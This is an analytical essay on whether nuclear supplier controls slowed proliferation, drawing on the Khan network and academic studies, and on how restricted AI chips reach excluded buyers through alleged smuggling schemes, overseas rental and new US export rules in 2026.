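Tenet wrote that the CIA had worked against Khan's network throughout his seven years at the agency. According to his memoir, if the agency acted on the first evidence of a sale, it would lose its sources and the rest of the network could rebuild, but if it waited to find every supplier, the goods would keep moving.

British intelligence had evidence by April 2000 linking Khan to a buyer in the Middle East, probably Libya. By July 2002 it had concluded that his network was central to Libya's nuclear programme. The British and American governments kept watching to learn more about the network and its other customers, and moved against the network in 2003 when Libya's progress began to look dangerous.

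Most of Libya's purchases, including the bomb documents, arrived between April 2000 and the seizure. In South Africa, Tradefin spent three years building the pipework for Libya's plant. A South African official estimated that the pipework amounted to 200 tons of equipment worth about $33 million (Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*).

The CIA's defence was that it watched Khan so closely that he could do little harm. This is fairly convincing for the hardware, because Libya never got rotors for its P-2s and officials later shipped the equipment out. It is less convincing for the bomb documents, which reached Libya well over a year after the British had made the connection. The network also had electronic copies of weapon design information. An early seizure might not have prevented those copies, but waiting could not recover them.

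Waiting also had benefits. A seizure in 2000 might have caught a couple of sample machines and left the suppliers free to start again. By late 2003 the agencies knew the factories, middlemen and shipping routes, and they had the recording that Kappes used in November, all of which made it harder for Libya to keep lying.

The secrecy also hampered export controls, though. In June 2003 the CIA told Congress only that Libya "continued to develop its nuclear infrastructure". Licensing officers in Turkey and South Africa probably did not know that anybody was building an enrichment plant, so they had little reason to question the local workshops.

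By acting, the agencies put their informants at risk. Before the seizure, the CIA warned Tinner and others that Khan would suspect a mole. Other members of the network also had time to react. The Mail & Guardian's *SA's nuclear bazaar* (2006) reports that someone in South Africa allegedly received a text message that began "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all". The pipework was still in its containers when investigators came for it in September 2004, so the delay did less damage there than it could have.

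### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, less than three months after Khan's televised confession. It requires every state to make it a crime for private individuals and groups to produce, acquire or transfer nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure related materials on their territory and enforce effective export controls. These obligations apply even to countries such as Malaysia that had never joined a suppliers' group, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines apply only to governments that choose to adopt them.

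*Limits on the Use of Force in Maritime Operations* notes that the resolution gives navies no new right to board foreign ships on the high seas. The resolution also focuses on private traffickers, which fits the factory in Malaysia better than the trade with North Korea, where Pakistan's own government may have been involved. And it leaves each government to write and enforce its own laws.

States report on their progress to a committee of the Security Council. By August 2025, 185 had submitted a first report and eight had not, according to a UN meeting record. Submitting a report is weak evidence of enforcement. Malaysia, for example, told the UN about its controls six years before it passed the Strategic Trade Act. As of March 2026, six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had export control laws (UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026)). That is considerable progress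 for the region, but the other five could replace Malaysia as a manufacturing base or transit route.

The committee has limited means to help them. In March 2026, Security Council members complained about vacancies in the committee's group of experts, and the committee had no chair to deliver its annual briefing. In August 2025, the UK government blamed "unwarranted objections" by some committee members for keeping the experts away from outreach events (*The United Kingdom reiterates its call for all states to fully implement*, 2025). The committee published its first technical guide to national export controls more than 21 years after the resolution. It is now updating its records of each country's laws for a full review in 2027.

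## Did supplier controls slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

Export controls have probably delayed several nuclear weapons programmes and made them more expensive. The evidence that they stopped any country from building a bomb is much weaker, because the countries that gave up their programmes usually had other reasons, such as American protection or the threat of losing it.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

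In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. According to Asterisk, he was relying on a secret study that named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China, Israel, India and South Africa eventually acquired them. The other four never did, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

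Export controls can explain only part of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs) argues that a country needs both the willingness and the opportunity to build a bomb. Export controls reduce the opportunity. A reliable ally reduces the willingness, and the United States had promised to defend Australia, Japan and West Germany, which gave them less need for a bomb of their own. Scheinman (2021) lists several causes that operated together, including these guarantees, cooperation between the major powers and a widely shared norm against new nuclear states.

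The effects of sanctions are especially hard to separate from those of export controls. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that American threats of sanctions have worked since the late 1970s, but that their success is mostly hidden because governments that fear sanctions tend not to start a weapons programme. The programmes that exist therefore belong mainly to governments that sanctions were never likely to stop. Export controls could have a similar hidden effect, because a government that expects every supplier to refuse may never begin. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) published its guidelines in 1978, at about the time the threat of sanctions became serious, so either could explain a later slowdown.

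### How much does foreign help matter?

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) tried to measure the value of "sensitive nuclear assistance", which he defined as help designing or building a weapon, significant quantities of weapons-grade material, or help building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. He excluded ordinary reactors and scientific exchanges.

His data cover 156 countries year by year from 1945 to 2000. He used a Cox hazard model to estimate how much assistance changed the risk that a country without nuclear weapons would acquire them in a given year. After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances, he found that assistance raised this risk by 711 per cent, to about eight times that of a similar country without help. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, the increase was 338 per cent. When he compared recipients only with countries that closely resembled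 them, it was over 1,200 per cent.

These percentages depend on very few events. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only three of them, Israel, China and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig still found an effect when he removed each of the three in turn. But the margin of error is wide. For the 18 countries with weapons programmes, his published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.12 to about 17 times the risk without assistance.

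Suppliers also chose whom to help. Moscow gave China parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1958, partly to strengthen it against a possible American attack. A government that badly wants a bomb will search harder for a supplier and work harder at home, and Kroenig had no direct measure of that determination. He also describes Egypt as a country that got nowhere because suppliers kept refusing it, yet his list of recipients includes Egypt, for French help with reprocessing in 1980.

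Kroenig's results are better evidence about foreign help than about export controls. The Soviet Union helped China, and France helped Israel, before the NSG existed, and China helped Pakistan while outside it. If assistance speeds up a programme, refusing it should slow the programme down, but only if no other supplier steps in. Controls on nuclear goods also do little to stop a country from industrialising, and Kroenig found that domestic industry mattered more than foreign help. Countries that made their own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had about thirty times the risk of acquiring nuclear weapons of countries below that threshold.

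Matthew Fuhrmann studied the civilian help that Kroenig left out, using data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) concluded that even training scientists or supplying a research reactor made a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Fuhrmann cited Iran as one example. It secretly experimented with reprocessing between 1988 and 1992, using fuel pellets it had irradiated in its Tehran research reactor. If he is right, the suppliers' guidelines had a large gap, because they allowed reactor sales under inspection.

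But civilian help and interest in a bomb may have a common cause. Fuhrmann himself found that suppliers favour their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and such countries often face threats that might make them want nuclear weapons anyway. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* is more reassuring about nuclear power. Dozens of countries have bought reactors and only ten have built a bomb, so even if Fuhrmann's effect is real, the added risk from a typical sale must be small.

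### Do rival suppliers help the bomb to spread?

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) attributes the spread of nuclear weapons to competition among sellers. When several countries want the same contract, the buyer can play them off against each other to get a lower price, better technology and looser conditions. The great powers want to prevent this, and can do so by forming a cartel whose members all refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants and insist on inspections. But this requires the great powers to cooperate, which is harder when they are intense rivals or when there are more of them.

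India's early purchases show how suppliers competed. In 1951 India signed an agreement with France that was meant to lead to a research reactor, and it let other Western suppliers know it had offers. A British official complained that Britain was "running a bad third to the French and the Americans". In 1955 Britain supplied the design for India's first research reactor, on terms that gave India more control than France had offered. An American firm, Vitro International, later helped design the reprocessing plant at Trombay, apparently without needing an American licence.

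Gheorghe tested her theory on a chronology of nuclear trade from 1939 to 2014, covering 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Seven of the ten countries that have ever had nuclear weapons acquired them by 1974, while the United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals. Only two more did so between 1975 and 1990, when relations had improved and the two governments cooperated in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). After 1991, with the United States dominant, North Korea acquired nuclear weapons and South Africa gave them up.

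South Korea is a good test of supplier controls because it sought nuclear technology just as the suppliers began to cooperate. In 1969 President Richard Nixon told American allies to do more for their own defence and began reducing American forces abroad. President Park Chung Hee responded by seeking at least the ability to build a bomb quickly. He approached Canada for heavy-water reactors and France for a reprocessing plant. American intelligence analysts estimated that South Korea could have a nuclear weapon within ten years.

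The United States first offered South Korea a share in a multinational reprocessing centre. South Korean officials welcomed the idea, hoping to use it to bargain with France, so the United States turned to the suppliers instead. France agreed to withdraw its offer of a reprocessing plant if somebody compensated it. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea gave up the French plant. The United States also threatened to cut off funding for reactors it had already sold and to end all nuclear trade. By January 1976 South Korea was backing down. Its scientists later tried enriching uranium in a laboratory built with American help, but could not make enough for a bomb, and the government abandoned the effort by 1981.

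The case supports Gheorghe's claim that suppliers have to act together, since neither Canada nor France could have blocked both purchases alone. It is weaker evidence that the NSG was effective, because the group's guidelines would have permitted the French sale. France withdrew because of American pressure, and South Korea gave in because it needed American money and troops. If South Korea had not depended on the United States, Park might simply have turned to another supplier after the same refusals.

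Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, offers two simpler explanations for the overall trend. Treaties, inspections and export rules accumulated over the decades and may have reduced proliferation regardless of relations between the great powers. Suppliers also learned from experience. The United States promoted nuclear exports in the 1950s and became more careful after India's test showed the danger. Early thinks that only evidence from the coming decades can distinguish these explanations from Gheorghe's. Gheorghe predicts more proliferation as power spreads among several rival states, but her data end in 2014.

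Another problem is that Gheorghe's data include sales of entire facilities but not of component parts. By that measure, trade in enrichment technology almost stopped after 1975, but Pakistan bought its enrichment plant in pieces during those years, and workshops in Switzerland, Turkey and South Africa later made equipment for Libya. The suppliers' cartel was therefore better at stopping the sale of complete plants than at stopping the trade in parts that replaced it. In her later book, *Market of Doom*, Gheorghe presents Brazil as a latecomer that faced suppliers' restrictions, although West Germany had sold it both enrichment and reprocessing technology.

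She treats Iran and North Korea as exceptions that support her case, because they had to get enrichment technology from Pakistan, which was outside the cartel. This is reasonable for Iran, but North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium before Khan's centrifuges arrived, so it had another route to a bomb.

### Can a country build centrifuges without help?

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former State Department adviser, thinks the argument about suppliers is largely out of date. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly every state can now make a basic centrifuge of the kind developed in the 1960s, without foreign help or materials that exporters could control. Machine tools that were advanced in the 1950s are now ordinary.

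Kemp's evidence comes from the history of about twenty centrifuge programmes and from interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. MIT News' *3 Questions* reports that more than a dozen of the countries developed the technology independently. Many of these, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Kemp concludes that most governments stop short of building one because they value good relations with the rest of the world more than a weapon. He also concludes that policy should concentrate on the threats and ambitions that lead a few governments to decide otherwise.

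One of his examples comes from the United States. Gernot Zippe, who had helped develop a simple centrifuge in the Soviet Union, reproduced it at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960. The Union Carbide Nuclear Company then worked on a faster version. By Kemp's account, which the National Security Archive cites, a team of no more than 15 people had mastered the technology within 15 months. This shows that a small team can do the work, although this one had a proven Soviet design and worked for an experienced government contractor.

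Union Carbide's conclusions fit both sides of the argument. The company reported that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant for weapons, but would need help from more experienced countries to do so quickly. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* notes that Pakistan later got such help.

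Other specialists put more weight on suppliers. Governments that seek nuclear weapons rarely build their programmes alone, and at a Carnegie Endowment (2010) event, Kroenig and David Albright discussed how states, firms and smuggling networks help them. This does not directly contradict Kemp, because a country may buy what it could eventually have made itself. But Iran and Libya both paid middlemen for centrifuge technology, so they evidently thought buying it would save time or trouble.

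Iraq is a harder case for Kemp's argument. Between 1981 and 1991 it tried to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, chemical enrichment, ion exchange and lasers before settling on magnets, and it spent many billions of dollars without getting a bomb. Kemp suggests that poor management may explain Iraq's failure and says it does explain Libya's. But he also accepts that technical obstacles make the effects of poor management worse. His account therefore implies that export controls still matter against badly run programmes, which have included some of the most worrying ones.

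Kemp's argument is strongest for industrial countries with competent engineers. Sweden could have built centrifuges whatever its suppliers decided, so something other than supplier controls must have held it back. His evidence doesn't show that Pakistan could have built its plant as quickly without Dutch drawings and European parts. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* describes his conclusion as a call for policy to rely less on supply restrictions, which is easier to defend than abandoning them.

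### When buyers become suppliers

A successful buyer can pass the technology on, as China did after receiving Soviet help and as Khan did after equipping Pakistan. In 2004 the researchers Chaim Braun and Christopher Chyba called this kind of trade "proliferation rings". They worried that countries such as Pakistan, Iran and North Korea could supply one another with technology that established exporters withheld. They also saw that the secret trades in missiles and nuclear technology had become intertwined.

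This makes a failed control more harmful than it first appears. Suppliers that let Pakistan buy an enrichment plant in the 1970s also created a future exporter outside their group, with its own workshops and contacts. By the time the suppliers agreed on dual-use controls in 1992, Khan had been selling to Iran for five years.

Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist, is less worried about these rings. According to Kroenig, Montgomery argues that drawings and parts are not enough without the practical knowledge that engineers gain from running a programme. Libya's case supports this, since it had boxes of equipment but nobody trained to run a plant. But suppliers can provide that knowledge by sending people. In the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until an enrichment facility was fully working.

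Gheorghe adds that few buyers dared to deal with suppliers outside the NSG, because doing so would immediately bring American pressure. That threat deterred Khan's three customers less, because they already had poor relations with Washington. The rings therefore supplied some of the governments that the NSG most wanted to exclude.

### Prevention, delay and visibility

An export control can prevent a country from getting a bomb, delay the bomb, or make the programme more expensive and easier to notice. The best evidence for prevention comes from sales of whole plants. France cancelled its sales of reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, and neither country found a replacement supplier in time. But Pakistan had already started buying centrifuge parts, and it built its bomb with enriched uranium instead of plutonium. Blocking one route prevents a bomb only if the country has no other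 route or loses interest in looking for one.

Delay is easier to see. The table compares how long Pakistan and Iran took to enrich uranium after they first approached foreign suppliers.

| | Pakistan | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| First known approach or purchase | August 1975, for inverters from a Dutch company | 1987, for drawings and a few parts from Khan's network |
| First enriched uranium | April 1978 | End of the 1990s at the earliest |
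| Time taken | Under three years | More than ten years |
| Source of expertise | Khan, who had worked with the Dutch and German designs | Three researchers until 1993, with occasional advice from middlemen |
| Source of parts | Mostly European firms, including Urenco's own suppliers | Largely second-hand or poor-quality parts from the network |

Pakistan enriched uranium seven months before Britain controlled inverter exports, so its programme shows how fast a buyer could move when most of the goods were uncontrolled. Iran started later, when few suppliers would deal with it, and took longer, as one would expect if controls caused delay.

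Supplier controls can't fully explain why Iran took longer than Pakistan. Iran chose to assign only three people to its centrifuge work in the early years, and it had no one like Khan on its staff. Controls might have delayed Iran by several years, but two countries are too few to support a more precise estimate.

*Preventing Black-Market Trade in Nuclear Technology* (Bunn, Malin and colleagues, 2018) reaches a similar judgement from a wider range of cases. It accepts that nobody can stop the illicit trade completely, but finds that blocking purchases has sometimes slowed weapons programmes and raised their costs, which gave diplomats more time. The extra time matters because governments change their minds. Lisa Langdon Koch, a political scientist who studies nuclear programmes, describes them as a series of decisions in which leaders speed up or reverse course as resources and threats change.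 Each year of delay gives other governments more opportunity to persuade those leaders to stop, or for the leaders to decide to stop themselves.

The most underrated benefit of supplier controls may be that they let governments see foreign orders. A small centrifuge plant is very hard to find, as Kemp emphasises, so these orders can be the first sign that one exists. Pakistan's inverter order was such a sign for Britain, as Stewart notes, though officials heard of it only because the manufacturer chose to tell them. A licence requirement would have brought it to their attention anyway.

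Strict controls can also make a nuclear programme harder to detect. A country that cannot buy parts abroad may learn to make them at home, where foreign governments have fewer chances to notice. Iran moved towards making its own parts when it replaced the P-2's steel rotor with a carbon-fibre one.

Early warning also helps only if governments act on it, and the United States eased its pressure on Pakistan once it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

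## How do restricted AI chips reach excluded buyers?

Restricted AI chips reach excluded buyers much as centrifuge parts did. A company in a third country orders them in its own name and sends them on. A newer route is renting, which lets a customer in Shanghai use a chip in Malaysia over the internet without importing it. American prosecutors have described the smuggling in detail, but courts have tested few of their allegations.

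### What the United States restricts

The restricted chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar processors, which do the huge number of multiplications needed to train and run an AI model. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading ones, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. Server makers build the chips into machines for data centres, usually eight to a machine.

Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has required licences to export the most capable chips, and servers that contain them, to China. The same restrictions cover other countries under an American arms embargo, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the rules by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the aim is to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get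 for developing frontier AI models. The controls also apply to many chips made abroad with American technology, so the United States can restrict what a Taiwanese factory sells, a power that nuclear supplier countries seldom had over one another's firms.

BIS rates chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

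Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse a licence to send such a chip to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The applicant has to show that:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for their own orders
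- shipments of the product to China and Macau will be no more than half of those to customers in the United States
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment
- the Chinese recipient will screen the people who use the chips remotely

Nvidia's next generation of data-centre chips, Blackwell, is mostly too powerful to qualify. BIS also kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies that want chips outside China. A Chinese firm therefore has some hope of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, but will probably be refused if it wants them for its own data centre in Malaysia. This gives it a reason to buy chips in Malaysia through somebody else.

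### The Super Micro case

The most detailed account of chip smuggling comes from a case that federal prosecutors in New York opened in March 2026. They charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of a server maker; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors have not named the company, but the Associated Press identified it as Super Micro Computer of California.

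The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang told executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Prosecutors say the manufacturer assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, which sent them on to the company. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Traders in Dubai had moved centrifuge parts to Libya in much the same way.

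Before any government saw the paperwork, the manufacturer's compliance team was supposed to check who would use the servers. The defendants and Company-1's executives therefore allegedly prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user. They bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers this way in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

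In August 2025 the manufacturer audited Company-1's stock. The real servers had already left for China, so the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with non-working replicas, staging thousands in all. When the Commerce Department later planned its own inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, moved them onto some of the same replicas and their boxes, and repacked everything in the manufacturer's packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded them.

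An inspector who counted boxes and compared serial numbers could have passed that warehouse, but switching on a few machines would have exposed the dummies at once. The more serious weakness was inside Super Micro, since prosecutors accuse two of its senior staff of helping to deceive its compliance team. The company says it is cooperating with the investigation and that the defendants broke its policies.

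Each of the three faced charges of conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The export charge carries up to 20 years in prison and the other two up to five years each. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), citing a court filing of 9 October 2026, reports that Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts. His plea makes the conspiracy hard to doubt, but it does not prove the case against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, or Chang, who is still at large.

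### The charges involving Megaspeed

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth defendant, the Chinese businessman Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao, Liaw and Chang diverted servers to China for customers including Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Shao allegedly paid for servers, arranged their shipment and used his own companies to hide the real buyers. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Prosecutors say some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military.

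Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that the server maker stopped dealing with Megaspeed in about late February 2025 because Megaspeed could not pass its checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and said in a text message that Megaspeed was the real buyer. That July he allegedly urged Shao to order another 256. Inquisitr compiled this account, partly with AI tools, from news agencies and the Justice Department.

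Prosecutors have not said that Megaspeed is Company-1, and the dates suggest it isn't. The server maker had already blocked Megaspeed by that spring, when the largest known shipments of Company-1's purchases went to China. If they are separate companies, Liaw and his associates had at least two sets of buyers, and blocking one did little to stop the trade.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025, about four months after the server maker had acted. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company did so because Megaspeed would not open some boxes for inspection. The charges do not accuse Nvidia or Huang of taking part in the alleged smuggling (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Huang told a Senate committee in December that diversion was hard to control because it probably came from Nvidia's "customer's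 customer's customer".

That describes the supply chain fairly, since Nvidia sells to server makers, which sell to data-centre companies and brokers. But it does not show that Nvidia could do nothing about Megaspeed, a customer it knew well enough to inspect. Nvidia's handling of Megaspeed has also become a political issue because Huang has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, who led Megaspeed until 2025 and is not related to him. He told lawmakers that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

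### Other prosecutions

Several smaller cases follow the same pattern. MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026), a notice from a Maryland law-enforcement centre, describes an alleged attempt to buy chips from a Californian company and send them through Thailand. The table adds three earlier American cases and one from Singapore. The routes are those prosecutors alleged when they announced each case.

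| Defendants and date announced | Goods | Alleged method |
|---|---|---|
| Three men in Singapore, February 2025 | Servers worth about $390 million | False statements to server suppliers about the end user; servers went on to Malaysia |
| Geng and Yang, California, August 2025 | Nvidia H100s and other GPUs | Freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia |
| Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen, Florida, November 2025 | 400 Nvidia A100s, with attempts to send newer chips | A supposed property company as the buyer; shipment through Malaysia and Thailand |
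| Hsu, Yuan and Gong, Texas, December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s | False shipping papers, and new labels under an invented brand; Hsu had pleaded guilty |
| Zheng, Kelly and English, March 2026 | Chips worth millions of dollars | Shipment through Thailand |

These cases are a poor sample of the whole trade. They over-represent smugglers who used American suppliers, banks or warehouses, because American investigators can find those smugglers most easily. Sales between two companies in Asia are much less likely to end in an American court.

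### How many chips get through?

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they worked from reported deals and other partial evidence. The Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months of 2025.

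The Super Micro case allows a rough check. Eight-chip servers of this type cost about $300,000 to $500,000 each in 2024 and 2025. Dividing prosecutors' dollar figures by those prices gives the following ranges.

| Alleged amount | Servers | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| $510 million sent to China in a few weeks of 2025 | 1,000–1,700 | 8,000–14,000 |
| $2.5 billion bought by Company-1 in 2024 and 2025 | 5,000–8,300 | 40,000–67,000 |

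The second row is an upper limit for this buyer. Prosecutors give $2.5 billion as the amount Company-1 bought, though news reports often describe it as the value of the diverted servers. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an FBI official mentions only "hundreds of servers" going to Chinese customers. That count is probably too low, because the defendants allegedly needed thousands of dummy servers to stand in for ones they had already shipped.

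If the allegations are true, a single scheme may have moved about 10,000 chips in a few weeks. That was the low end of Grunewald and Fist's range for all of 2024, so the total for 2025 was probably well above 10,000. The scheme is much weaker evidence of whether the total was closer to 100,000 or to several hundred thousand.

Everything Company-1 bought would have made up between a fifth and a third of Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, which had about 200,000 Nvidia chips in 2025. The $510 million batch would have made up about 4 to 7 per cent. The largest clusters have grown since then. By late 2025 Amazon had one for Anthropic with nearly 500,000 of its own chips, though each is slower than Nvidia's best.

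Smuggled chips can help a capable developer even if there are too few to fill a frontier cluster. The 256 servers that Liaw allegedly wanted Shao to order would have held 2,048 chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, one of the strongest open models of late 2024, on the same number of H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed to comply with earlier export rules. However, the computing power needed to stay at the frontier has risen steeply.

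### Renting chips abroad

A company that rents computing power sends its data to someone else's chips and gets the results back. Until November 2026, American rules mainly controlled where the chips went, so a data centre in Malaysia could import Nvidia servers lawfully and rent them to a Chinese customer, who did not need dummy servers or false labels to use them.

The Wall Street Journal described one such case in June 2025. Four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia that March, each with a suitcase of 15 hard drives, because sending so much training data over the internet would have been slow and conspicuous. Their company had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a local data centre. They planned to train a model there and take it home.

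Renting has drawbacks, because the data-centre owner can see how much computing power the customer uses, can cut off access, and may have to answer questions from the American government. A Chinese military laboratory would presumably prefer its own chips, but for a commercial AI company that needs many chips for a few months, renting may be cheaper and safer than smuggling.

### The rule of November 2026

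On 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule, effective that day, that tightens controls on both shipping and renting AI chips. The rule is meant to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. BIS chose these countries because of the risk of diversion, and the first three appear repeatedly in the smuggling cases. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for many other countries, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia. Buyers in the five newly added countries are exempt if they or their ultimate parent have their headquarters in the United States, but the exporter must report the sale.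 An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence.

The part on renting applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another embargoed country. "Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million. At about 15,800 per chip, that is roughly 760 H200s, or 95 eight-chip servers. If the 300 servers in Malaysia held chips of that class, their combined TPP was about 38 million, three times the threshold.

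BIS also tried to close some ways round the limit. Data centres that work together as one system count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between two linked buildings. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a data centre that bought its chips for Malaysian customers needs a licence before it gives Chinese customers more than the limit. Existing services above the limit may continue if the operator obtains a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. An operator that fails to do so will "face future export restrictions", a threat that matters mainly to companies that expect to buy more American chips.

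### Objections to the rule

One criticism of the rule is that BIS did not write it. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The authorship matters more because BIS will have to interpret and enforce the rule, and Morrison Foerster find several parts of it uncertain, including how to count linked data centres. They also call BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rental deals "contestable". Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment.

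The licence requirement for renting depends on what the supplier knows, which was also the weakness of catch-all controls on nuclear goods. A Chinese company could rent through a firm registered in Singapore with a nominal local owner, so the data centre's customer would appear to have no Chinese parent. American law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so an operator that ignores plain warning signs still risks liability, but one that is honestly deceived does not.

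A customer could also rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected operators. This would help it run finished models, because each site can answer users separately. Training one large model that way is much harder, because the chips have to exchange results constantly over fast connections. The limit therefore seems well suited to obstructing large training projects, but it is easier to evade for running finished models.

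Exempting American buyers looks like favouritism to governments in Southeast Asia that want local companies to own data centres. The security argument for the exemption is that American companies have more to lose from breaking American law, and prosecutors can reach their managers and records. The rental control applies to them too, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still can't sell unlimited computing power to Chinese customers. But an American headquarters doesn't guarantee honest staff, as the Super Micro case illustrates.

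### Buying from Chinese chip makers

An excluded buyer can also look for a supplier that doesn't need American permission. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, sells AI chips called Ascend. In 2025 it was offering small numbers of an older model to customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, according to Bloomberg. In May of that year, BIS warned that using Ascend chips could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to design or make them. The warning may deter a bank or a multinational company with business in the United States, but it is unlikely to deter a Russian or Iranian buyer already under American sanctions.

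Production has been the main limit on China's exports of AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. Huawei largely does not dispute that it is short of manufacturing capacity. Its Chinese customers wanted more chips than it could supply, so exporting on any scale would have left them with fewer.

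American rules are meant to preserve that shortage. They restrict sales to China of the machines that make advanced chips, and the production of such chips by foreign factories for Chinese designers. Under the second restriction, a foreign factory, such as one in Taiwan, must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. The November rule left fewer ways to show that a chip is not controlled.

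Jensen Huang has long argued that controls give foreign markets to Huawei. Huawei had few chips to spare as of 2025, so his argument was stronger about the future than about the present. But the new licence requirements give buyers in Malaysia or Brazil more reason to consider Chinese chips, and Huawei could weaken the controls by meeting only part of that demand. Other nuclear exporters had a similar fear in 1974, that France would sell whatever they withheld, but France already had reactors and reprocessing plants to sell.

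### Inspectors and location checks

BIS has few people to check where chips go. In 2025 it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, a region with hundreds of data centres. The officer also covered every other kind of controlled American product. The November rule will bring many more licence applications from the region, and each approved sale creates another site someone may need to visit.

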